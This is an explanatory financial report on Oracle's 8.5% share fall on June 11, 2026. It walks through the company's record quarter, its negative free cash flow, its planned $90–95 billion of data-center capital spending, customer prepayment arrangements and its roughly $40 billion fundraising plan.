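# Oracle's share price fall of June 2026 and the borrowing behind AI data centers

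## What happened to Oracle's shares on June 11, 2026?

Oracle's shares fell 8.5% on June 11, 2026, one day after the company reported a record quarter, because it planned to spend and raise more money for data centers than investors expected. The fall cut about $49 billion from Oracle's market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Oracle is a software company that made its name with a database large organizations use to store and search their records. In recent years it has also built data centers, filled them with AI chips and rented the computing power to AI developers, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

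Oracle was long a small player in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Reuters reported in *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026) that this changed when Oracle won very large data-center contracts from OpenAI and Meta and began to compete harder with Amazon and Microsoft. Its older software business is still larger. In its June 10 results release, Oracle (2026) reported software revenue of $24.5 billion for the year to the end of May, down 1% from the year before. Revenue from cloud infrastructure, which includes the AI data centers, rose 77% to $18.1 billion.

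### From the results to the close

Oracle's shares had been swinging widely before the results came out. Fund Library's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL : NYE)* (2026) shows that they rose 30% in three trading days, to $248.15 on June 1, then lost most of that gain. They fell 9.6% on June 5, the worst day of the decline, as investors sold AI chip stocks across the market, according to the Miami Herald. On Wednesday, June 10, they closed at $201.26, their fourth daily fall in a row.

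Oracle published its results that afternoon, after the New York Stock Exchange had closed. Shares also trade in the evening, but with few buyers and sellers, so prices can swing sharply. Oracle's shares first fell 5%, which Babu (2026), writing for Reuters, linked to the company's plan to raise nearly $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. At 5 p.m. New York time, executives began a conference call with analysts. Hilary Maxson, the new chief financial officer, told them that net capital spending for the coming year would be about $70 billion, which leaves out $20 billion to $25 billion of customer prepayments and timing effects. By 7:43 p.m. the shares were down 9%, SiliconANGLE reported in *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026). Axios, in *Oracle's data center spending worries investors*, put the after-hours loss at about 11%. The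 shares seem to have fallen in two steps, first on the fundraising and then on the spending, but evening prices are too erratic to be sure.

The shares fell further on Thursday. They traded as low as $175.28, 12.9% below Wednesday's close, and about 63 million changed hands, more than twice the usual number, according to MarketBeat (2026). They partly recovered in the afternoon and closed at $184.10, down $17.16, or 8.5%. On Friday they closed three cents higher.

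Most of the market rose that Thursday. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, gained 1.8%, its best day in two months, after President Donald Trump called off a planned attack on Iran. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) also noted that the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell sharply, from 4.55% to 4.45%, which should help a company that borrows a lot. Chip shares did best, with the main index of semiconductor companies up 7.9%, as RTHK reported in *US stocks see best day in 2 months as Trump touts deal* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion in the largest US initial share sale ever. Investors were willing to put money into AI and expensive projects that day, so Oracle's fall was specific to the company. Its shares trailed the S&P 500 by more than ten percentage points.

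### Why many reports say 11% or 12%

Many accounts of the day give a larger fall than 8.5% because their writers filed them while the exchange was still open. An early Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026), put the fall at 7.2% before the opening. A later Reuters version gave 12%. StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) gave 12.6% at 12:10 p.m., and the Associated Press's *US stocks jump, and oil prices fall after Trump calls off threat* (2026) gave 11.6% at about 1:45 p.m. The opening price comes from another MarketBeat (2026) notice.

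Oracle had about 2.876 billion shares, so each dollar off the price took almost $2.9 billion off its market value. That makes it possible to work out the loss at each point:

| Point on June 11 (New York time) | Share price | Change from $201.26 | Market value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the opening | $186.70 | −7.2% | $42 billion |
| Opening | $179.67 | −10.7% | $62 billion |
| About 1:45 p.m. | about $178 | −11.6% | $67 billion |
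| Close | $184.10 | −8.5% | $49 billion |
| Lowest price of the day | $175.28 | −12.9% | $75 billion |

During the day, Reuters reported that Oracle would lose $72 billion of its $578.8 billion market value if the shares stayed where they were. That became the most widely repeated figure, but the shares recovered nearly a third of the loss by the close. They ended the day down $17.16 each. Across 2.876 billion shares, that was a loss of $49.4 billion, which left the company worth about $529.5 billion.

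Reuters attached the same condition to its statement that this would be Oracle's biggest one-day drop since January 2025. The final drop was smaller than those on June 5 and on December 11, 2025, when the shares fell 11% to $198.85. Fortune (2025) attributed the December fall to Oracle raising its forecast of capital spending for the year by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. June was therefore at least the second time in six months that investors had sold heavily on news of Oracle's spending plans.

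The reason buyers returned on Thursday afternoon is less clear. The general rally explains only a little, because the S&P 500 was already up 1.4% at about 1:45 p.m. and added less than half a percentage point after that, while Oracle regained three. Oracle may have risen with other AI shares, some of which climbed much faster than the index in those hours. Marvell Technology, a chip designer, went from a gain of 6.6% to 11.1%.

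When Oracle's market value falls, its shareholders bear the loss and the company loses no cash. But a lower share price makes one part of its fundraising more expensive. Oracle planned to raise $20 billion through an at-the-market share sale, in which a company sells new shares gradually on the exchange at the current price. That would take about 99 million new shares at $201.26, and about 109 million at $184.10. At the lower price, existing shareholders would be left with a slightly smaller part of the company for the same $20 billion.

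### Software shares in Europe

The selling reached Europe before New York opened. SAP, the German business-software company that competes with Oracle, was down 4.4% in the Reuters story, and the French technology-services firm Capgemini was down 3.6%. Both shares had fallen further by the close. Hathi and Cherian (2026), in *European shares snap four-day losing streak as investors weigh ECB rate hike*, gave closing losses of 6.6% for SAP, 4.2% for Capgemini and 5.8% for Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software. European exchanges close late in the New York morning, so trading there ended before Oracle's afternoon recovery.

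Oracle's news was only part of the cause of SAP's 6.6% fall. The wealth-management arm of the Swiss bank UBS had lowered its view of European technology shares from "attractive" to "neutral", citing high valuations and a renewed focus on AI, and Reuters reported that the downgrade was already putting pressure on the sector when Oracle's news arrived. Nobody can say how much of SAP's fall came from each. In the report on Oracle's results, Babu also mentioned an older worry that AI tools might take over tasks companies now buy software for. That worry applies to SAP whether or not Oracle overspends on data centers.

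European chip stocks rose, as chip stocks did in New York. ASM International, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, gained 7.3%, and BE Semiconductor gained 6.6%. The broad European technology index ended the day 1% higher even though its software companies fell.

### Basic terms

Oracle's fiscal year runs from June 1 to May 31 and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began ten days before the shares fell. News reports often drop the word "fiscal", which can mislead. Babu wrote that Oracle would raise the $40 billion "in 2027", which sounds like January 2027 at the earliest, but this referred to the fiscal year, which had already begun. Oracle said on June 10 that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar year 2026. It could keep to that and still borrow between January and May 2027, in the same fiscal year.

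The analysts' consensus is the average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and research firms publish about a company. Data firms collect these forecasts, and their averages differ a little because they do not all survey the same analysts. For the quarter that ended in May, Oracle's revenue was $19.18 billion, which "beat" the consensus of $19.10 billion by less than half a percent. Investors also compare a company's plans with their expectations, so shares can fall on the day after a record.

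Oracle's capital spending, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and buildings, was $55.7 billion in fiscal year 2026, above its target of $50 billion. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash that year. Its free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capital spending, was therefore minus $23.7 billion. A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the gap from its savings or find someone else to pay for it.

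The contract backlog is revenue from signed contracts that the company has not yet earned. It appears in the accounts as remaining performance obligations, or RPO. Oracle's backlog was $638 billion at the end of May 2026, about nine and a half times its revenue for fiscal year 2026. Oracle can record that revenue only as it delivers the service, and it must first build the data centers needed for much of that work.

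Leverage is a company's debt divided by its EBITDA, its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the last two are accounting charges for assets as they age). A company with $100 billion of debt and $25 billion of EBITDA has leverage of 4. Stock-market websites often print a different ratio, debt to equity, which compares debt with the shareholders' capital on the company's books. The figure of 3.66 that MarketBeat gave for Oracle on June 11 is a debt-to-equity ratio, not leverage.

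Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Investment grade means a rating of at least BBB- from S&P or Baa3 from Moody's. Bonds rated lower, starting at BB+ on S&P's scale, are called junk or speculative grade. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk debt they will hold, so a borrower that drops below investment grade loses some of its lenders and usually has to pay the others higher interest.

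## How could profit set a record while cash ran out?

Oracle's profit rose while it used up its cash because the cost of a data center reduces cash and profit at different times. Oracle pays for servers and buildings when it buys them, but deducts their cost from profit gradually over the years it uses them. In fiscal year 2026, its capital spending was $55.7 billion, while such deductions reduced profit by only $7.6 billion.

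### The record quarter

Oracle (2026) reported in its June 10 release that revenue for the three months to the end of May was $19.2 billion, up 21% from a year earlier. Cloud infrastructure brought in $5.8 billion of that, up 93%. Revenue from cloud applications, which customers use over the internet for work such as accounting and personnel management, grew 10% to $4.1 billion. Software revenue, from licenses and support, fell 2% to $6.8 billion as customers moved to the cloud. Services and hardware made up the rest.

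Full-year revenue rose 17% to $67.4 billion, and cloud infrastructure accounted for $7.9 billion of the $10.0 billion increase. Support contracts for older software still brought in more than cloud infrastructure over the year ($19.8 billion against $18.1 billion), but infrastructure overtook them in the last quarter.

Operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax, also grew, by 20% to $6.1 billion in the quarter and by 17% to $20.6 billion in the year. Net income, the profit after interest and tax, rose 37% to $17.1 billion for the year, partly because Oracle sold investments.

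### Which earnings figure to use

Earnings per share is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Oracle published three versions of it:

| Earnings per share | Fourth quarter | Growth | Fiscal year 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard US accounting rules (GAAP) | $1.45 | 21% | $5.83 | 34% |
| Adjusted (non-GAAP) | $2.11 | 24% | $7.63 | 27% |
| Adjusted, without one-time investment gains | $2.03 | 20% | $6.83 | 13% |

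The adjusted figures for the fourth quarter leave out $1.2 billion of pay in shares, $0.8 billion of restructuring costs (mainly severance pay), and $0.4 billion for the declining value of assets from companies Oracle had bought. Oracle's headline figure of $2.11 therefore excludes the one-time cost of layoffs, but it includes a one-time gain on investments. The lower figure of $2.03 excludes both.

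The figure without the gain is also fairer to compare with forecasts, which rarely include such gains. Constellation Research's *Oracle delivers strong Q4, but AI infrastructure kills free cash flow* (2026) and Bowman's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (2026) both give the analysts' consensus as $1.96. Oracle beat it by 15 cents on the headline figure and by 7 cents without the gain.

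The gains matter more for the full year. Without them, adjusted earnings per share grew 13%, more slowly than revenue. Most of the money came from Oracle's large stake in the chip designer Ampere Computing, which the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought in November 2025. Oracle received $4.3 billion in cash and recorded a gain of $2.7 billion, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Oracle also sold warrants (rights to buy shares) in the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. The Ampere sale fell in Oracle's second quarter, so the extra eight cents in the fourth quarter probably came from Bloom.

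Without the gains, Oracle also narrowly missed its own target for the year. Doug Kehring, then Oracle's principal financial officer, had told investors in October to expect $6.85 a share (Kehring, 2025, *Oracle Financial Analyst Meeting Financial Outlook*). His target evidently left out the investment gains, since a target of $6.85 that included them would have meant almost no growth in the rest of the business.

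### From profit to free cash flow

Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. Oracle sets that life at six years for servers and network equipment. Suppose it pays $6 billion for servers and switches them on at the start of a fiscal year. Its cash falls by $6 billion that year, but depreciation lowers its profit before tax by only $1 billion that year and in each of the next five. After the first year, the servers have reduced cash by $5 billion more than they have reduced profit.

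Oracle also doesn't begin to depreciate equipment until it is installed and ready for use. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $40.0 billion of "construction in progress", mostly servers, network equipment and building improvements for its data centers. It had paid for most of this, but none of it had yet reduced profit through depreciation.

A company's cash flow statement starts from net income, reverses the charges that took no cash, and then adjusts for money that came in or went out at a different time from the matching revenue or cost. Oracle's figures for the last two fiscal years, in billions of dollars, run as follows (rounding makes some sums differ slightly):

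| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| Depreciation | +3.9 | +7.6 |
| Amortization of acquired assets | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| Pay in the form of shares | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| Deferred taxes | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Investment gains and other items | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Customer prepayments for hardware | 0 | +4.6 |
| Other timing differences | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Cash from operations** | **20.8** | **32.0** |
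| Capital spending | −21.2 | −55.7 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−0.4** | **−23.7** |

Cash from operations was far higher than net income in both years. The software business needs little equipment, and its customers usually pay for a year of support in advance. But capital spending rose by $34.4 billion in one year, about three times the increase in cash from operations.

Oracle reported that cash from operations grew 54%, but part of that growth came from customers who paid $4.6 billion in advance so that Oracle could buy hardware for their contracts. Without these prepayments, cash from operations would have grown 32%, and free cash flow would have been minus $28.3 billion. The prepayments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle now owes those customers years of computing service.

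The $4.6 billion in prepayments all arrived in the fourth quarter, so it raised only that quarter's free cash flow. Oracle (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $0.4 billion in the first quarter, minus $10.0 billion in the second, minus $11.5 billion in the third and minus $1.9 billion in the fourth. Without the prepayments, the fourth quarter would have been minus $6.5 billion, still better than the second and third.

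Oracle's cash balance actually rose over the year, from $10.8 billion to $31.3 billion, because the company raised much more from lenders and investors than it needed to cover the shortfall in free cash flow. Free cash flow leaves out dividends, the regular payments to shareholders, which took another $5.8 billion and brought the shortfall to about $29.5 billion.

### Why gross margin fell by five points

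Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a company's products and services. For Oracle these include the rent, power and depreciation of its data centers. Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts that gross margin had fallen by about five percentage points over the year, according to the machine-made transcript in Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. The cost lines in the accounts give a fall from 70.5% to 65.8%. Yet Oracle kept almost the same share of its revenue as operating income:

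| Out of every $100 of revenue | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of products and services | $29.5 | $34.2 |
| Sales, research and administration | $35.0 | $30.0 |
| Amortization of acquired assets | $4.0 | $2.5 |
| Restructuring and other | $0.7 | $2.7 |
| Operating income | $30.8 | $30.6 |

Part of the fall in gross margin came from Oracle renting out more computing power, which earns less profit per dollar of revenue than selling software. Cloud infrastructure grew from 18% of revenue to 27%. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, described a margin of 30% to 40% for this business on the June call. If infrastructure had earned a margin in that range in both years, and everything else had kept its 2025 margin, the shift alone would have lowered Oracle's gross margin by 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points. This estimate is rough because Oracle's accounts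 do not show a separate gross margin for infrastructure.

Maxson also blamed the opening of new data centers. A site costs money before all of its computers bring in revenue, so its margin is poor at first and should improve as customers take up the remaining capacity. Oracle's infrastructure expenses rose by $5.7 billion in the year, almost the whole increase in the costs of its cloud and software business.

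Sales, research and administration made up for this by taking five dollars less out of every hundred dollars of revenue. Their share fell because revenue grew 17% over the full year while these costs barely changed, going from $20.1 billion to $20.2 billion. Oracle's cuts came in the fourth quarter, when the same costs fell 6% from a year earlier and sales and marketing alone fell 10%.

Oracle recorded $1.8 billion of costs in fiscal year 2026 for a restructuring plan that consisted mainly of layoffs, and it expects the plan to cost up to $2.1 billion in total. It linked some of the savings to its own use of AI. Its adjusted earnings include the savings from a lower wage bill but leave out the severance pay.

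### When depreciation catches up

Depreciation nearly doubled in fiscal year 2026, and it would keep rising for a while even if Oracle stopped buying equipment. If the $40.0 billion of construction in progress were all servers with a six-year life, they would add $6.7 billion a year to depreciation once they were running, almost as much as the whole charge for 2026. The actual increase should be somewhat smaller because part of the money went into building improvements, which usually last longer than servers.

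Depreciation on equipment that is already running will also rise. The original cost of Oracle's computers, network equipment and other machinery rose from $30.3 billion to $59.6 billion during the year. Much of the new equipment was in use for only a few months, so Oracle recorded only part of a year's depreciation on it. Depreciation had already reached $3.2 billion in the quarter from June to August 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and gross margin was about 60%.

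How long profit stays ahead of cash depends on how spending grows. A company that buys $6 billion of servers every year, each with a six-year life, records depreciation of $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and the full $6 billion from the sixth year on. From then, the purchases reduce profit and cash by the same amount each year. If spending keeps growing, as Oracle's has, depreciation stays below it. If spending later falls, depreciation will exceed it, and Oracle's cash flow will look better than its profit.

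The six-year life is an estimate. If servers became obsolete after four years, depreciation on $40 billion of them would be $10 billion a year instead of $6.7 billion. Oracle would have paid the same cash for them but would have to buy replacements two years sooner.

Interest on Oracle's debt reaches the profit figures much faster. It rose 29% to $4.6 billion in fiscal year 2026, and in the fourth quarter it was 47% higher than a year earlier. Oracle subtracts interest after calculating operating income, so the steady operating margin does not reflect it.

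### What Oracle forecast in June

Oracle kept its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast at $90 billion, 34% more than in 2026, and raised its forecast of adjusted earnings to $8.05 a share. That is 18% above the $6.83 it earned without investment gains, but 6% above the headline figure of $7.63. For the first quarter, from June to August, it expected revenue to grow 27% to 29% and adjusted earnings of $1.72 to $1.76 a share. Maxson said growth would speed up in the second half of the year, as more data centers opened.

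In October 2025, Kehring's targets for fiscal year 2027 were $85 billion of revenue and earnings of $8.00 a share. By June, Oracle had added $5 billion to expected revenue but only five cents to expected earnings per share. With about 2.9 billion shares, five cents a share comes to roughly $150 million. Expected total profit may have risen by more than that, because Oracle planned to sell new shares, which would divide the profit among more shares.

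Maxson said that gross margin would fall again in fiscal year 2027, for the same reasons as before, but gave no figure. She expected infrastructure margins to improve rapidly once the new sites reached their full contracted revenue.

Oracle can still increase its profit if it holds its other costs down. If spending on sales, research and administration stayed at $20.2 billion while revenue reached $90 billion, it would fall from 30% of revenue to about 22.5%, enough to offset a 7.5-point drop in gross margin. Maxson seems to have had something like this in mind, since she said operating costs would fall slightly in dollars. In the transcript she says this about data centers, but that is probably a transcription error, because the cost of running them is rising fast and earlier in the call she had used "operating costs" to mean sales and marketing and the expenses listed after it.

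The larger profits are supposed to come later. Maxson reaffirmed Oracle's long-term targets for revenue to grow by 31% a year and adjusted earnings per share by 28% a year from fiscal year 2025 to 2030. Kehring's yearly targets show that Oracle expected earnings to be lowest relative to revenue in 2028. Oracle earned 10.5 cents a share for each billion dollars of revenue in fiscal year 2025. His targets imply 9.4 cents in 2027 and 8.2 cents in 2028, before recovering to 9.3 cents in 2030.

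## How much does Oracle plan to spend, and on what?

Oracle plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal year 2027 and expects to fund about $70 billion of it itself. Most of the remaining $20 billion to $25 billion comes from customers who pay in advance for hardware. News reports on June 10 and 11 used both totals, often without explaining the difference.

### Reported and net spending

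Reported capital spending is the full figure in the accounts. On June 10 Oracle also published a measure of its own, net cash capital spending, which leaves out customer prepayments and some timing effects:

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 (plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Target set in December 2025 | 50 | – |
| Reported capital spending | 55.7 | 90 to 95 |
| Customer prepayments | −4.6 | −20 to −25, including timing effects |
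| Timing effects | −3.3 | (in the line above) |
| Net cash capital spending | 47.7 | about 70 |

On the reported measure, spending would grow by 62% to 71% in fiscal year 2027. On the net measure it would grow by 47%.

The timing effects come from Oracle's dealings with the outside manufacturers that build most of its cloud equipment. Oracle sometimes buys components and supplies them to these companies, and its accounts treat part of the cash that then passes between them as short-term financing. Most likely, a manufacturer pays Oracle for the components while it assembles them, and Oracle pays that money back when it takes the finished servers. In fiscal year 2026 Oracle received $3.3 billion more from this financing than it paid out. If that is how the payments work, Oracle will have to pay that money back later.

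Oracle's own documents call the $20 billion to $25 billion "prepayments" from customers, so this money arrives before Oracle buys the hardware. Reuters' account of the conference call, *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*, mistakenly calls it "repayments" and adds that Maxson gave no timetable for them. The machine-made transcript on Moomoo has the same mistake in one place.

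### How large was the surprise?

The analysts' consensus estimate for Oracle's capital spending in fiscal year 2027 was $67.66 billion according to data from the firm LSEG published by Reuters, and $71.77 billion according to SiliconANGLE. Neither outlet specified whether its figure was for reported or net spending, but both were almost certainly for reported, because Oracle first published the net measure that day.

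Oracle's plan was therefore $22 billion to $27 billion, or 33% to 40%, above the LSEG consensus. Anyone who used the $70 billion that Maxson mentioned first would have put the plan only $2.3 billion above that consensus, and slightly below the higher consensus. Some analysts may already have left customer-funded chips out of their forecasts, since Oracle had described such contracts in March. In that case, the true surprise would be somewhat smaller than $22 billion.

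The rating agency S&P Global Ratings had to raise its forecast by even more. It had expected capital spending of $60 billion, PPC Land (2026) reported. It also raised its forecast of Oracle's cash shortfall for the year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even after counting the customer prepayments as income. So S&P expected Oracle to find more than half of the extra spending elsewhere.

For most of a year, analysts underestimated how much Oracle would spend. In September 2025, they expected it to spend $36 billion in fiscal year 2026 (S&P Global, 2025), but it spent 55% more. In the quarter it reported in December, Oracle spent $12 billion, while analysts had expected $8.25 billion (Fortune, 2025).

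### When customers pay for the chips

In an ordinary AI contract, Oracle buys the chips with its own or borrowed money, and the customer pays to use them over several years. In March 2026 Oracle said that in most of its new large AI contracts, the customer instead prepays for the chips or supplies them.

Under a prepaid contract, the customer pays Oracle up front for the chips. Oracle buys them, owns them and installs them in a data center. It then records the prepayment as revenue as it provides computing power, so that part of its revenue brings in no new cash.

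Accounting rules treat a large prepayment like this partly as a loan from the customer. Oracle records interest on the money at roughly the rate it would pay a lender, according to *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies*, a note to its annual accounts. If a customer pays $1 billion for computing that Oracle delivers two years later, and the rate is 5%, Oracle records about $103 million of interest expense over the two years and then about $1.103 billion of revenue. It pays the interest in computing power instead of cash. The actual amounts were immaterial in fiscal year 2026, when the prepayments had only just arrived.

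With customer-supplied hardware, the customer buys the chips from the manufacturer and has them delivered to Oracle. The customer presumably still owns them, since Oracle pays nothing for them. Oracle provides the data center, the network, ordinary processors, storage and security, and keeps the whole system running. The customer pays Oracle for this during the contract.

For $10 billion of chips, the three arrangements compare as follows:

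| | Ordinary contract | Prepaid | Customer-supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys the chips | Oracle | Oracle, with the customer's money | The customer |
| Who owns them | Oracle | Oracle | Presumably the customer |
| When the customer pays for them | During the contract | Before Oracle buys them | When it buys them |
| Added to reported capital spending | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Added to net capital spending | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

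By June, Oracle counted $75 billion of hardware in contracts under which customers prepay or supply the hardware themselves. Under an ordinary contract, Oracle would have had to pay for this hardware from its own cash flow or with money from lenders or shareholders. The total is more than one and a half times the $48 billion Oracle raised from lenders and shareholders in fiscal year 2026, but it covers several years of purchases. Oracle had received only $4.6 billion in prepayments by the end of May.

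Oracle still needs a lot of its own capital because most of its backlog is older than these contracts. The backlog was already about $524 billion at the end of November 2025, before the quarter when Oracle first reported them. Customers have also taken over only the cost of the chips, so Oracle pays for much of the other equipment at each site. Magouyrk told analysts that he could not predict how future contracts would divide among the three types.

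### Which figure to watch

The net figure better shows how much spending Oracle has to fund itself. If a customer prepays $5 billion and Oracle spends it on chips, reported capital spending rises by $5 billion, but Oracle needs no new loan. Maxson gave this as her reason for introducing the measure. According to PPC Land, S&P also viewed the prepayments favorably because they match Oracle's spending more closely to money coming in.

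Subtracting net capital spending from cash from operations counts customer prepayments twice, because they both raise that cash and reduce net spending. For fiscal year 2026, this gives a shortfall of $15.7 billion ($32.0 billion minus $47.7 billion). Removing the $4.6 billion of prepayments from cash from operations gives the correct shortfall of $20.3 billion. Free cash flow was lower, at minus $23.7 billion, because it excludes the $3.3 billion from manufacturers.

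Reported spending is also the better guide to Oracle's later costs, because Oracle owns the prepaid chips and has to depreciate their full price. The money from manufacturers probably only delays a payment. In fiscal year 2026, that money made up 42% of the difference between the two measures. Oracle has not said how much of the $20 billion to $25 billion for fiscal year 2027 will come from manufacturers, so the prepayments could be well below $20 billion.

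Both measures understate the construction program because they leave out customer-supplied chips and most of the cost of the buildings. Oracle rents nearly all of its roughly 181 data center locations, according to its annual report, and the rent is a separate commitment.

### What the money buys

Oracle rents the buildings, so most of its capital spending goes on servers, network equipment and improvements such as wiring and cooling. Companies usually measure the size of an AI data center by the electric power it can supply to its equipment. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

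Oracle delivered more than 1.2 gigawatts of capacity to customers in fiscal year 2026. In June, Magouyrk expected the company to deliver almost another gigawatt between June and August. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that it delivered 850 megawatts in that period.

The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the $90 billion to $95 billion Oracle plans to spend in fiscal year 2027 should bring nearly 3 gigawatts of capacity into service. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* estimates that this capacity would generate more than $30 billion in revenue a year once it is fully used.

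On these figures, Oracle's spending per gigawatt will fall from about $46 billion in fiscal year 2026 to a little over $30 billion in 2027, but the actual cost of a gigawatt has probably not fallen that much. The 2026 spending includes much of the $40.0 billion of equipment that was not yet in service at the end of May, and much of that equipment's capacity will count toward 2027. Customer-supplied chips also add gigawatts without adding their price to Oracle's spending.

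On the June call, Magouyrk went through Oracle's five largest sites:

| Site | Contract signed | Delivery to customer | Progress in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Not given | Under way | 42% delivered; another 35% due within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | From the first half of 2027 | 115 megawatts of power available, over a month early |
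| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | From the first half of 2027 | Power to come from Bloom Energy fuel cells |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025 | From the second half of 2027 | No details given |
| Saline, Michigan | October 2025 | From the second half of 2027 | Core of the network ahead of schedule, due by the end of 2026 |

The dates are given in calendar years, so Port Washington and Saline will deliver nothing until fiscal year 2028. Oracle's spending on them before then cannot bring in revenue in the same fiscal year. Shackelford County and Doña Ana County may also deliver little before June 2027, depending on when in the half-year they start.

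Most of the capacity for fiscal year 2027 must therefore come from places other than these four. Abilene can supply only about a sixth of Morningstar's estimate for the year. AlphaSense's summary gives 618 megawatts as 75% of the Abilene campus, so the whole campus is about 820 megawatts. As of June, Oracle had yet to deliver 58% of that, or a little under half a gigawatt.

Morningstar wrote that the biggest projects were on or ahead of schedule and that Oracle's sites generally begin service within 18 months of the contract. The dates for Shackelford County and Doña Ana County fit that timeline. Port Washington and Saline will take at least 20 months.

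The five sites are part of Stargate, a program Oracle is building with OpenAI and SoftBank. The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year* puts the program's planned size at nearly 7 gigawatts and the projected investment at more than $400 billion. Spending at this level would therefore have to continue well beyond fiscal year 2027. Oracle predicts further increases in the following years in its annual report, and Morningstar expects more than $100 billion in fiscal year 2028 and $150 billion in 2030. Oracle can postpone some purchases if it runs short of money, but its annual report does not give their value.

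### Why Oracle exceeded its 2026 target

Oracle overspent by $5.7 billion. On the June call, a Guggenheim Securities analyst asked whether rising component prices, especially for memory, were the cause. Magouyrk said they were not, and that Oracle had bought equipment sooner. "My job is to try to spend the money a little bit faster," he said, because earlier spending can bring earlier revenue.

CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reports that Magouyrk blamed both component costs and faster spending. This is probably mistaken, because in the transcript, though it is machine-generated, he twice rejects component prices as the cause, in different words.

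S&P cited component costs and new contracts to explain why it had raised its forecast for fiscal year 2027 from $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion, whereas Magouyrk was talking about the final quarter of fiscal year 2026. Both could be right if Oracle had fixed the prices of the equipment it received that spring but had to pay more for later orders.

Buying servers early would normally reduce the next year's spending. Oracle's plan for fiscal year 2027 was much higher than analysts expected, but that does not disprove Magouyrk's account. Oracle signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts in the same quarter, and the equipment for them could easily cost more than the $5.7 billion of early purchases.

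Prepaid contracts may also explain much of the overrun. Oracle set its target in December, before it first reported such contracts, and received $4.6 billion of prepayments in the last quarter of the fiscal year. If it spent that money on hardware before the end of May, customers paid for about four fifths of the overrun. Net spending was $47.7 billion, which is below $50 billion.

### Who pays when components cost more

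Magouyrk said that Oracle protects its profit margins with two kinds of pricing. It agrees to a fixed price when it knows its costs, either because the equipment is already running or because it has locked in the cost of space, power, staff and components. When delivery is too far off to lock in those costs, the contract price can change with them. If memory prices rise before Oracle builds the data center, the customer pays more.

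Oracle's annual report is more cautious. In it, Oracle warns that shortages have sometimes raised its hardware production costs by amounts it may not be able to pass on, that it has at times had to accept worse terms from suppliers of AI chips and memory, and that higher energy costs can reduce margins where customers pay a fixed price. Companies list every risk they can think of in such reports, so these warnings do not contradict Magouyrk. But his method works only if Oracle has locked in all the important costs before it fixes a price.

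Even when a customer covers the whole price increase, Oracle usually has to pay it first. If equipment prices rose by 10%, a $70 billion spending plan would grow to $77 billion. Oracle would need the extra $7 billion within the year, while its customers would pay it back over the length of their contracts.

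## Where does the money come from?

Oracle expects to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders in fiscal year 2027. That includes a $20 billion share sale that it had announced in February but not yet begun, so only about half of the total was news on June 10. The rest of its spending has to come from operations, customer prepayments, and the $31.9 billion of cash and securities it held at the end of May.

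### The February program

On February 1, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in calendar year 2026 to build capacity for customers such as OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. About half would come from a single bond sale and half from shares or securities that convert into shares. Oracle chose this balance to protect its investment-grade rating.

Oracle raised $30 billion of the $50 billion within days by selling $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and later turn into ordinary shares. Oracle (2026) reported in March that investors had ordered far more of these securities than it was selling. The remaining $20 billion was to come from the at-the-market share sale, but Oracle had sold none of those shares by May 31.

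*Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026), from the capital markets publication IFR, described the package as enough to pay for the year's capital spending. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) left open whether $50 billion would be enough. That doubt was justified, because the analysts' forecasts IFR quoted put Oracle's spending in fiscal year 2027 at $62 billion, and by June Oracle planned to spend about $30 billion more than that.

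### What was new on June 10

The February program ran by calendar year and the June plan runs by fiscal year, so the two overlap:

| Billions of dollars | February program (calendar 2026) | Raised in fiscal year 2026 | June plan (fiscal year 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, September 2025 | – | 18 | – |
| Bonds, February 2026 | 25 | 25 | – |
| Convertible preferred shares | 5 | 5 | – |
| At-the-market share sale | 20 | 0 | 20 |
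| Further debt or equity | – | – | about 20 |
| **Total** | **50** | **48** | **about 40** |

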